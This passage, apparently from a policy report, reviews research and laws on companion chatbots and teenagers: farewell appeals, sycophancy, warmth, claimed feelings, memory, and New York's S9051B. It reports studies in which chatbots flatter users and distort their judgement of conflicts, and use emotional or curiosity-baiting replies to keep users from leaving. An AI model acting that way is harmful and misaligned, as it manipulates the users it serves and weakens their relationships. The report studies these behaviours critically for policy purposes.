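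In a third experiment, 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The cruder tactics raised the average from 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply to 74 after restraint and 70 after "I need you", but it was only 43 after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Market pressure might therefore remove the crudest appeals and leave the fear-of-missing-out reply, which is the most effective. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data are less clear, because participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed it without minding much. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a webinar summary, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive manipulative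 intent.

All of these participants were adults, and none of the experiments followed anyone beyond a single session. An extra minute of chat does not show that a user is attached to the chatbot. It could matter for someone who says goodbye to a companion at midnight every night, but the experiments did not measure sleep or repeated use.

### Flattery changes judgement

Researchers have isolated flattery, or sycophancy, better than any of the other three. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies described the poster as not at fault in 51% of cases.

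In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Even so, they trusted the model more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

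The outcomes here are judgement, trust and the intention to return, not attachment. But the harm doesn't depend on attachment. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old she was right to cut off a jealous friend, she can lose the friend without growing fond of the chatbot. The harm doesn't seem to depend on a persona either. In a separate experiment, 804 people read replies to invented dilemmas. Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the replies were sycophantic and whether their style was humanlike or machine-like, and the effects of sycophancy held across styles.

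*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including a three-week study that comes closer to measuring attachment. After three weeks with a sycophantic model, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

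This seems to conflict with the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warmer and probably more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on social health. But the two teams asked different questions. A drop in satisfaction with recent interactions could come before a rise in loneliness, or it could have no lasting effect.

A chatbot and a vulnerable user may strengthen each other's mistaken beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. No people took part, so the simulation shows how a chatbot may adapt to a paranoid user but not how a real patient would respond. The same researchers say there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people's beliefs easier to shift. In one study they cite, seeing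 a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

### Warmth and the relief of feeling heard

Warmth has benefits. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), an experiment on emotional support for verbal harassment, people felt more heard after reading a language model's reply (average rating 5.43) than after reading one from a human expert (4.15) or non-expert (4.39). They also felt better able to cope. The experiment measured immediate support, not attachment, and it didn't isolate empathy, so other differences between the replies may have contributed.

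Feeling heard may also explain why companions can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by De Freitas and others, compared the effect of feeling heard with that of how well the chatbot performed, such as by answering quickly and keeping track of the conversation. The researchers expected feeling heard to matter more, because much loneliness comes from a perceived lack of emotional support. De Freitas and colleagues later summarised this work as showing that companions can alleviate loneliness and that feeling heard drives the effect.

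The relief may not last. According to the review by Li and colleagues, evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness over time is still emerging. In the trial with first-semester students, a highly supportive chatbot did no better than a journal, and participants in the French trial ended up lonelier. These results are compatible with short-term relief, since a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

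To feel heard, a user needs a reply that shows some understanding of what she has written. A chatbot can show this by saying "That sounds like a miserable afternoon", without claiming to have feelings or urging her to stay, so a rule against those two practices would probably preserve most of the comfort. Flattery is harder to separate from the comfort, because people feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with them. A rule against sycophancy might make some conversations less comforting even as it improved the advice.

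### When a chatbot denies having feelings

A chatbot can claim to have feelings, avoid the subject or deny having any. Researchers have mostly compared claiming feelings with avoiding the subject, as in the Jamie experiment.

The effect of denying feelings is much harder to assess. The transparent transcript that Kim and colleagues showed to adolescents included a denial, and the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues strengthened the impression that AI is conscious. But both studies varied the chatbot's whole conversational style, so neither isolates the effect of adding one sentence of denial to an otherwise identical reply. A researcher could easily test this by giving half the participants "I don't have feelings, but that sounds like a miserable afternoon" and the other half the same reply without the denial.

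A plausible guess is that a notice saying the chatbot has no feelings would change what people believe about it more than how they feel towards it. The notice might change neither if the rest of the conversation contradicts it. A user who sees the message "I missed you" below the notice has good reason to treat the notice as legal small print. Lawmakers can also stop false intimacy without requiring such a notice, by forbidding messages like "I missed you".

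### Labels tell most users what they already know

Many proposed rules require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Most users of an openly labelled product know that it is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the 509 people who saw no label correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot. About 30% of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels by having 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label. Another saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships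 and wellbeing.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly reduced trust, perceived objectivity and the intention to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. None of the banners made people feel less understood or cared for, and none reliably changed how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

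The researchers had planned to treat a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. The confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings include benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20 on people's feeling of being in the right, so a small benefit remains possible. Sycophancy itself shifts this outcome by about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the confidence interval that Cheng and colleagues published. Even a benefit of 0.20 would therefore undo only about a third of the effect.

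Labeling a chatbot as AI can matter when people didn't already know that it was. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that found, according to its title, that AI can help people feel heard but that "an AI label diminishes this impact". Disclosures can also cover a chatbot's aims. According to its subtitle, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Together with the finding that suspicion weakens curiosity after a goodbye, this suggests that people can sometimes use information about what a chatbot is trying to do, although the sycophancy warnings show that giving them such information doesn't always work.

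### Could reminders cause distress?

Unlike a banner, the reminders that some laws now require interrupt a conversation every few hours. In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may fail or even cause harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case.

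They argue that users already know their companion is a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them, tease them or tell the whole school, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore encourage the disclosures that build attachment. It could also deepen the loneliness of someone whose only source of comfort is the chatbot. The two researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders might contribute to suicidal thinking. They refer to one young person's final message, but it does not show that a reminder played any part.

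Some evidence supports the claim that knowing a chatbot is a machine can be painful. One companion user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote of feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. But nothing suggests that a reminder prompted the thought.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's two main points are also in tension. If reminders are useless because users already know they are talking to a machine, it is not obvious why reminders should upset anyone. Both points can be true if users know this but don't always have it in mind. A girl who knows that her companion is software may not think about it while she describes a bad day, and a reminder at that point could upset her without teaching her anything. Timing would then be very important. In the banner experiment, the plain label didn't make people feel any less cared for, which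 is mildly reassuring, but the researchers didn't recruit isolated users or measure distress.

It is therefore plausible that reminders cause harm, and also that regular reminders reduce attachment, but no study has directly tested either effect. A trial could settle much of this by giving existing companion chatbot users reminders at fixed times, only at calm moments or not at all, and measuring closeness and distress over several weeks.

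One reply to the objection is that a chatbot can state a boundary kindly. "You are talking to an AI" is a poor response to a teenager who has just written that nobody likes her. A chatbot could instead write, "I'm a program, so I can't sit with you tonight, but you deserve someone who can. Is your sister home?" This states the limit and directs her to a person. Dohnány and colleagues count both as boundary-maintaining behaviour, which they regard as partly a design choice. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend respectful boundaries and emotional support for users who want to leave. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo may not disagree, since they want researchers to work out the best phrasing (Michigan State University, 2026).

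Kind wording could also defeat the purpose, because a gentle, well-judged boundary can make the chatbot seem even more like a considerate friend. Adolescents found the chatbot fairly helpful in the transparent transcript, where it denied having feelings, although most preferred the other transcript.

### Why knowing it is a machine need not prevent attachment

People can become attached to a machine without believing it is alive. Tamagotchis, virtual pets that went on sale in 1996, had a tiny screen and needed regular feeding. Karpas recounts that children and adults cared for them despite knowing they were not alive. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few chatbot users are unaware that they are talking to a machine, and that knowing this doesn't change how the brain responds.

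People respond to conversation largely out of habit. Someone who reads an apt, sympathetic reply can feel understood before considering who or what wrote it, much as a reader can cry over a character they know is invented. Li and colleagues make a related point in their review, that users may implicitly attribute a mind to a chatbot while explicitly knowing it is artificial.

The farewell experiment recorded this habit. Participants knew that Jessie was an AI companion, yet when the researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, they classed 42.8% of the participants' responses as polite. One participant wrote "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had just seized by the arm in role play, offered to come back after eight. Such politeness is harmless in a brief exchange, but over months it may grow into a sense of obligation. *Anthropomorphism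 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, describes Replika users who treated the chatbot as having emotions and needs they were obliged to attend to, sometimes ahead of their own. Those accounts come from mental health posts on Reddit, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Knowing that a chatbot is software may still limit how people act on their attachment. A user who knows this is less likely to expect to meet the chatbot in person and may find it easier to delete. But a rule that relies on disclosure alone rests on the assumption that attachment comes mainly from a mistake about what the chatbot is, and there is little evidence for that.

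### Which of the four has the strongest evidence

The table ranks the four by how well researchers have isolated each one and shown that it affects people.

| Behaviour | Main evidence | What it affects | Tested on adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Randomised experiments by two overlapping teams, one lasting three weeks | Judgement, trust, where people seek advice | No |
| Appeal to stay | Randomised experiments by one team, single sessions | Time and messages after a goodbye | No |
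| Warmth | Four-week randomised trial that also varied other cues | Attachment, modestly | Only with written transcripts |
| Claim to have feelings | One randomised experiment of about 20 minutes | Sympathy towards the chatbot | Only as part of a wider style |

If attachment were the only outcome of interest, warmth would move to first place, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues measured attachment directly. The case against claimed feelings is the least developed of the four because it rests mainly on the short Jamie experiment.

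Appeals to stay would be the easiest of the four to test on teenagers without adding any risk. A companion company could switch them off for a random half of its existing users aged 13 to 17 and record how often those users leave when they say they will. A short weekly survey would show whether the extra minutes in the chat affect sleep or time with friends.

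## Memory of past conversations

A language model keeps no record of its users. When a chatbot remembers a user, other software has saved some text and added it to the model's input before the reply. Lawmakers can therefore limit memory to a set number of hours or days.

### Three kinds of memory

The most basic kind of memory is the text of the current conversation. The model receives the exchange again with each new message, up to a maximum length, so it can refer to something the user typed twenty minutes ago. Many chatbots also store facts about the user, such as the name of a pet or the date of an exam. In a third kind, the software adds summaries of recent chats to the model's input or searches old conversations for passages that seem relevant.

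Commercial systems combine these. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built a similar system based on technical reports and reverse-engineered accounts of popular chatbots. Before each reply, their software gathered up to 6,144 tokens of saved text (about 4,500 English words), starting with a core profile of the user, then session summaries, then notes on particular topics. After each session, the model could record new facts or delete old ones, and a filter excluded passing remarks from long-term storage.

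Suppose the teenager with the jealous friend writes on Thursday evening that she is dreading lunch tomorrow. Using only the current conversation, the chatbot could ask, "Is that because of the party you mentioned?" With a stored fact, it could ask, "Is Priya the friend who gets jealous?" By retrieving an earlier conversation, it could ask, "On Sunday you were going to tell Priya that it hurt. Did you get the chance?" The last question would probably make her feel most known, because it is what a friend would ask. The chatbot could ask it without having a human name, expressing emotion or claiming to care.

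### A clear difference in memory with little effect on attachment

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 999 participants had a chatbot with memory and 997 had one that started afresh each day. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised the user's facts, preferences and emotions, the chatbot's advice, and anything the chatbot had said about itself. The software added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions for later conversations.

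Participants noticed when the chatbot had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health, and its effects on attachment were mostly null too. It moved people's view of the chatbot from "tool" towards "friend" by 2.98 points and raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.53 points. A relationship-seeking style had about five times as large an effect on the tool-to-friend rating and more than twice as large an effect on the impression of consciousness.

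Kirk and colleagues suggest that a relationship-seeking style creates an illusion of personalisation. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. A warm reply such as "I know how much this matters to you" can suggest long acquaintance even when the model has access to only the last few lines. If warmth already makes people feel known, real memory adds less to that feeling.

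But the illusion is probably only part of the explanation. Real memory raised the rating by about 51 points, roughly four times as much as the warm style did, so people could easily tell real memory from warmth. They seem to have recognised that the chatbot remembered them, but they didn't seem to become much more attached to it.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found something similar in a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. They randomly assigned adults to one of three chatbots, and 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. One chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at the same rate in all three groups. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory and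 4.16 with no personal information.

This trial tested memory together with an instruction to use it. In the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, participants in the memory group were already less inclined to take its advice (by 0.35 standard deviations), perhaps because only the personalised chatbots had been told to tailor their replies. By the end, the memory group was also slightly less likely than the group without personalisation to find it acceptable to seek care from a chatbot. Neither result suggests that memory made the chatbot more appealing over the five days.

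### What people tell a chatbot that remembers

Memory may affect disclosure more than closeness. Participants in the DeepMind trial reported equally intimate conversations whether or not the chatbot remembered them. But the number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose faster with memory, by about 0.1 more per session. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The faster rise came from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple tests, so it needs replication. If it is real, people may tell a chatbot with memory more about themselves than they realise.

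*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations of about five minutes with a voice chatbot. The chatbot searched past sessions at each turn and opened each new session with something the student had said before. When students felt more remembered in one session, they were more comfortable disclosing personal matters in the next. A one-point rise on the seven-point memory scale predicted a 0.165-point rise in comfort.

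The association also ran the other way. Students who had enjoyed one session more, or felt more familiar with the chatbot, rated its memory higher the next time. Every student used a chatbot with the same memory system, so the study can't show what effect memory had. The memory scale also averaged two questions, one about remembering past conversations and one about whether the chatbot "understands me". A chatbot that responded attentively could score well on the second without remembering anything.

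People can find it easier to confide in a chatbot that says it will forget the conversation. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested this with 127 US adults in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. One chatbot, a "friendly stranger", said it wouldn't remember the conversation, and the other, a "friendly companion", said it would. Both asked the same questions in two short chats a day apart. When the first chat was about loneliness and lost relationships, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (5.92 against 5.20 out of 7). When the first chat was about hobbies, comfort didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots, and people were keener to continue with the companion (5.48 against 4.43).

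The second order is probably closer to how teenagers come to confide in a general-purpose assistant. Min and colleagues note that many people begin with everyday tasks and disclose sensitive matters only once they trust the chatbot. A girl who has had months of help with chemistry may find memory reassuring when she mentions her parents' divorce, but she might prefer a chatbot that forgets if her first conversation with it were about something painful.

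### Why users describe shared history as central

Users describe a much larger role for memory than the trials found. In the interview study *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), users of companion chatbots said they shared more over time because the chatbot seemed to remember past conversations. Some deleted particular conversations to control what the chatbot "knew" about them.

In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues classified as relevant to teenagers, users kept biographies for their characters and corrected the characters when they forgot details. One user kept reminding a character of their history, but it would forget again. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a memory came from ordinary life or from a chat. Namvarpour and colleagues call this continuity a "shared past".

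These accounts and the trials can both be right. The trial by Kirk and colleagues compared people who had memory with people who never did, so nobody lost a history they valued. People may hardly notice memory until it fails, and then care about it a great deal. One of Sumida's students said that after the chatbot forgot her cat's name, she stopped trying to build a relationship with it and began using it for speaking practice. Some Reddit users felt distress or even grief when chatbots lost their shared history or changed personality.

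The length of use may also matter. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total at most three hours and twenty minutes, which is little shared history. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year has far more to lose. Users may also think memory created a bond that came mostly from warmth, since Sumida's students rated the chatbot's memory higher after sessions they had enjoyed.

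I expect that limiting memory for new users would reduce average attachment only slightly, and that suddenly removing it from existing users would upset some of them. A trial could test the second effect by giving all participants a chatbot with memory for several months, then switching the memory off for a random half after fair warning. None of the experiments on memory described here involved adolescents under 18.

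### Noticing repeated signs of distress

The best argument for memory is that some warning signs only become clear over several days. Suppose 1% of teenage users are at serious risk, and that on any given day 30% of those at risk write something like "I'm tired of everything", compared with 5% of other users. After one such message, the chance that the writer is at serious risk is about 6%, and a chatbot with no memory of previous days could not improve on that estimate when the next message came. If the days are independent, three such messages on three consecutive days raise the chance to about 69%. The true increase would be smaller because real days aren't independent. A teenager who tends to exaggerate, for example, will do so all week.

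A chatbot may not make good use of the information it has. Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations based on chat histories donated by 22 adults. One language model played the user and another an assistant with memory. Halfway through 60 sessions, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The table shows how often the assistant then left out support that clinicians expected.

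| Crisis | User never mentioned it again | User brought it up again |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |

The most common omissions were not following up and not suggesting or working out a plan for next steps. The assistant did better when the user raised the crisis again, but a chatbot without memory might have improved too, since the user's new message referred directly to what had happened. Every simulated assistant had memory, so the study can't show how much memory helped.

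Remembering a crisis could also lead a chatbot to treat someone as fragile after she has recovered. In the anxiety simulations where the user didn't return to the subject, about 42% of the chatbot's advice was still aimed at calming her down once she was ready for longer-term support. Again, the study can't show whether memory was the cause.

### Privacy, and who else remembers

A chatbot's record of past conversations can help it notice distress, but it can also expose a teenager's secrets. If her brother picks up her tablet, he might see the chatbot ask about her self-harm. A companion chatbot could also use what it remembers to keep her talking, for example by writing "You told me nobody at school talks to you, so stay with me". According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), users may wrongly assume that conversations with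 chatbots about mental health have protections comparable to those between a therapist and a patient.

A chatbot that doesn't remember past conversations doesn't necessarily protect users from the company that runs it. In their experiment, Cox and colleagues logged every message to the "stranger" chatbot, which promised not to remember, although they did not read the messages. A company could likewise store full transcripts that its chatbot never uses. One Reddit user worried about this even with chat history turned off, while another found that old conversations they wanted to keep had disappeared. Rules on what the model may use therefore address a different risk from rules on what the company may store.

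### A crisis yesterday and a twelve-hour memory

A New York law that takes effect on 1 January sets a short time limit for minors' health and wellbeing information (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The news site AlgeriaTech quotes the limit as covering information acquired "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot at nine on Monday evening that she has been thinking about hurting herself. While that session stays open, the limit changes nothing. The chatbot can ask whether she is safe, give her a crisis line and encourage her to wake her sister. If the session is still open at half past eight on Tuesday morning, it can ask how she slept. But if she closes the session on Monday night and opens a new one an hour later, the quoted wording would bar the chatbot from using what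 she said earlier.

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot about a bad night on Monday, then asks for help with chemistry on Tuesday afternoon. A chatbot with a longer memory could first ask whether she had talked to her sister. One with a shorter memory can only ask how she is, and if she says "fine", it has no record to suggest otherwise. It also has no record that she has had three bad nights in a week. If she asks about the safe dose of a common painkiller, it may treat the question as routine, when Monday's conversation would have been a reason to check on her first.

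The limited chatbot can still respond to anything alarming she writes on Tuesday, because that is in the current conversation. If she mentions Monday herself, it can help, though she may have to explain everything again, which could be hard if she struggled to say it the first time. On Monday night, the most useful thing it can do is arrange help that doesn't depend on its memory, such as getting her to message an adult she trusts or save a short list of people to call.

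She might lose less from the limit than it seems if her assistant is like the one Min and colleagues simulated, which often failed to follow up anyway. She would lose more with a chatbot designed to check on users after a crisis. A narrower rule could let a company keep only the date and type of a crisis for a few weeks, and use them only for safety checks. This record would hold much less private information than a full history, but it could still be wrong, for instance if the software misclassified a line from a teenager's horror story as a confession.

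## Laws that ban particular features

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Most of the twelve are ways of talking, such as claiming to have emotions or flattering the user. The list also includes a twelve-hour limit on memory. Levy reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, a child-safety group that helped develop the bill, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

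### Which chatbots the New York law covers

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers much more than companion apps such as Replika. It defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It is hard to read this definition as excluding general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post on the bill, found no ruling or regulation that applies it to a particular product.

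The law exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", or for its own internal use. Chatbots in the first two categories must also be unable to respond on other topics. A shop's returns assistant that can discuss only parcels could qualify, since teenagers couldn't use it to talk about their personal lives. A homework helper that refuses to discuss anything else might qualify, although the law doesn't specify whether help with algebra counts as research assistance. ChatGPT can't qualify because it will discuss almost anything.

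### What the twelve clauses forbid

Two of the clauses concern content. Clause (i) covers outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse, and clause (l) covers sexually explicit material. Both would apply equally to a chatbot with no name and no claimed feelings. The other ten concern how the chatbot presents itself or tries to keep hold of the user. A chatbot may not:

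- (a) suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- (b) state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- (c) give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
- (d) engage in flattery or sycophancy
- (e) raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
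- (f) use health, wellbeing or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- (g) deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- (h) have any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation
- (j) encourage the user to keep secrets about their conversations, to withdraw from people or to avoid seeking help
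- (k) put engagement above its own safety guardrails

The plain reply to the teenager with the jealous friend would pass, but the humanlike reply would probably break this law several times. "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" claims a human past, and "I'm here with you" implies a personal relationship. "I'm really sorry, that hurts" could count as a claim to human emotion, although a court might accept it as politeness.

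The law regulates what the chatbot writes, so it doesn't matter who invented the persona. If a 15-year-old writes a backstory for a knight and the chatbot answers as the knight, the company risks violating clause (a). A chatbot that narrates a story about the knight in the third person doesn't suggest that it is the knight, so some of the storytelling that Blake and colleagues found on Character.AI's Discord server could continue.

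### Restricted until found to be an adult

A company may offer the twelve features to someone in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" (someone the company actually knows to be under 18) and the company has used an approved method to establish this. A company that never checks age can't meet the second condition, so it must give every user the restricted version. Adults who decline to prove their age also get this version, which can't, for example, mention a divorce they told it about last week.

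The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected that an age check for everyone contradicts the "actual knowledge" standard. In its memo against the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the group asked for a rule like California's, which applies when a company knows that a user is a minor. But the two New York conditions seem to work together. If a 16-year-old passes an approved check as an adult, the company has used the required method and doesn't know that she is a minor, so on the plain wording it may give her the full version. A company that avoids finding out users' ages doesn't get this protection.

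Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Her office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and a court order to stop the violations. It can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost a large developer far more than the fines. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each reply counts separately, 40 flattering messages to one teenager could bring $1 million in penalties.

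### How the bill changed

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026 after developing it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). The first version would have prohibited a chatbot from describing itself with personal pronouns, "including but not limited to" "I", "my" and "me" (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). Legislators removed that clause in the first amended version (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, amended, 2026) and changed the bill again before passing it.

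| Provision | January text | First amendment | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "my" and "me" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if put above the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| Fictional characters | Banned | Banned if human, alive or emotional | Banned if human, alive or emotional |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed, with punitive damages | Removed | Removed |
| Model developers as responsible parties | Yes | Yes | No |
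| Exemption for research and technical help | No | No | Yes, if the chatbot can't discuss other topics |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Dropping the pronoun ban was sensible. The Business Council had complained that a shopping assistant would break the law by writing "I found three options for you". In their experiments, Cohn and colleagues found no general effect of "I" in sentences of that kind.

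The change to the flattery clause made the law much broader. Under the January text, the state would have had to show that a chatbot put flattery above a user's safety. The signed law covers any flattery, however harmless, and doesn't define the term, so a chatbot tutor that opens with "Great question!" may be breaking the law.

Families lost the most from the amendments, which removed an injured user's right to sue. Under the January text, if a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. CCIA's *S 9051* (2026), a letter from a trade association for technology companies, argued that these standards were vague and would lead to expensive lawsuits and settlements unrelated to the strength of the claims. Legislators accepted its proposal to leave enforcement to the state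 but rejected its requests for time for companies to correct violations and for an age limit of 13 instead of 18.

The bill passed the Senate in June and then passed the Assembly unanimously (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). Groups on both sides then lobbied Hochul. CCIA asked her to veto the bill, warning of "a chilling effect on beneficial AI for youth" (*Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379*, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, urged her to sign the bill unchanged and counted more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners among its supporters.

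### When the law takes effect

The signed text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, and Levy reports the same date. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, reports that the governor's office mentioned only "the coming months", but Bot Mutiny refers to a news report that gave 1 June 2027.

The later date may come from the approval memo that the Senate lists with the bill. New York governors often use these memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to make in the next session. A memo can't amend a statute, so the date in law remains 1 January unless legislators postpone it.

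A delay would be understandable. Under the earlier drafts, companies would have had 180 days to prepare, so a law signed on 28 October would have taken effect in late April. The fixed date leaves them 65 days, and the attorney general may not have finished her regulations by then.

### China bans the result as well as the features

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age and from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. Providers must also remind people who have used a service continuously for two hours to take a break.

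The ban on inducing dependence targets an outcome, whereas most of New York's clauses target particular kinds of sentence. A company can't avoid the ban by rewording "I missed you", and it can keep a feature that turns out to be harmless. But a regulator has to choose a threshold for dependence, which researchers haven't agreed on, and then show that the chatbot induced it, which is hard because distressed people may seek out chatbots and then become dependent on them.

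The ban on virtual partners and relatives is easier to enforce because companies usually advertise these roles. It allows a fictional tutor or a detective in a mystery game, which New York's clause (a) would forbid if the character seemed human. It might not cover a general-purpose assistant that never calls itself a girlfriend but gradually comes to write like one.

The reminder appears only after two hours of continuous use, so a teenager who chats with a companion for 90 minutes after school and another 90 minutes at bedtime could never see it. The reminder may help people who lose track of time, but no trial has tested whether it reduces use or attachment.

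### Other US state laws

Earlier state laws relied mainly on disclosure and crisis procedures. New York's 2025 law requires companions to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and companies to have a procedure for users who mention self-harm. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) describes Hochul's open letter telling companies that the law had taken effect. The new law leaves the 2025 law in place, so a companion that follows every persona clause must still give the reminders.

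California's SB 243, also from 2025, was the first of these laws with protections specifically for minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexually explicit images, and its companion must tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* adds that, starting in July 2027, companies must report each year how often they used their crisis procedures. Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York legislators removed that kind of remedy from their bill.

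In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which regulates how companies manage risk. The law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful chatbot behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A company that has tested its chatbot carefully can point to that work if the chatbot behaves harmfully. Brinsa notes that New York offers no comparable process.

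Washington's House Bill 2225 and Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, both from 2026, go further than requiring disclosure but ban fewer features than New York's list. Washington forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including excessive praise meant to build attachment, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. It also requires reminders that the chatbot is artificial, every hour for minors and every three hours for other users. Oregon has a similar rule against simulated distress when a user tries to leave, and it lets injured users sue.

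These narrower bans cover some of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps giving when users say goodbye. But a ban on simulated loneliness or guilt would probably not cover the most effective reply in their experiment, "I want to say one more thing", because it expresses no distress. New York's ban on emotional appeals might not cover it either, unless the attorney general adds it under clause (h).

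### The evidence behind each persona clause

The table lists the New York clauses alongside the closest evidence from the studies described earlier. "Tested" means researchers varied the feature, alone or with other features, and measured people's reactions.

| Clause | Closest evidence | Grade |
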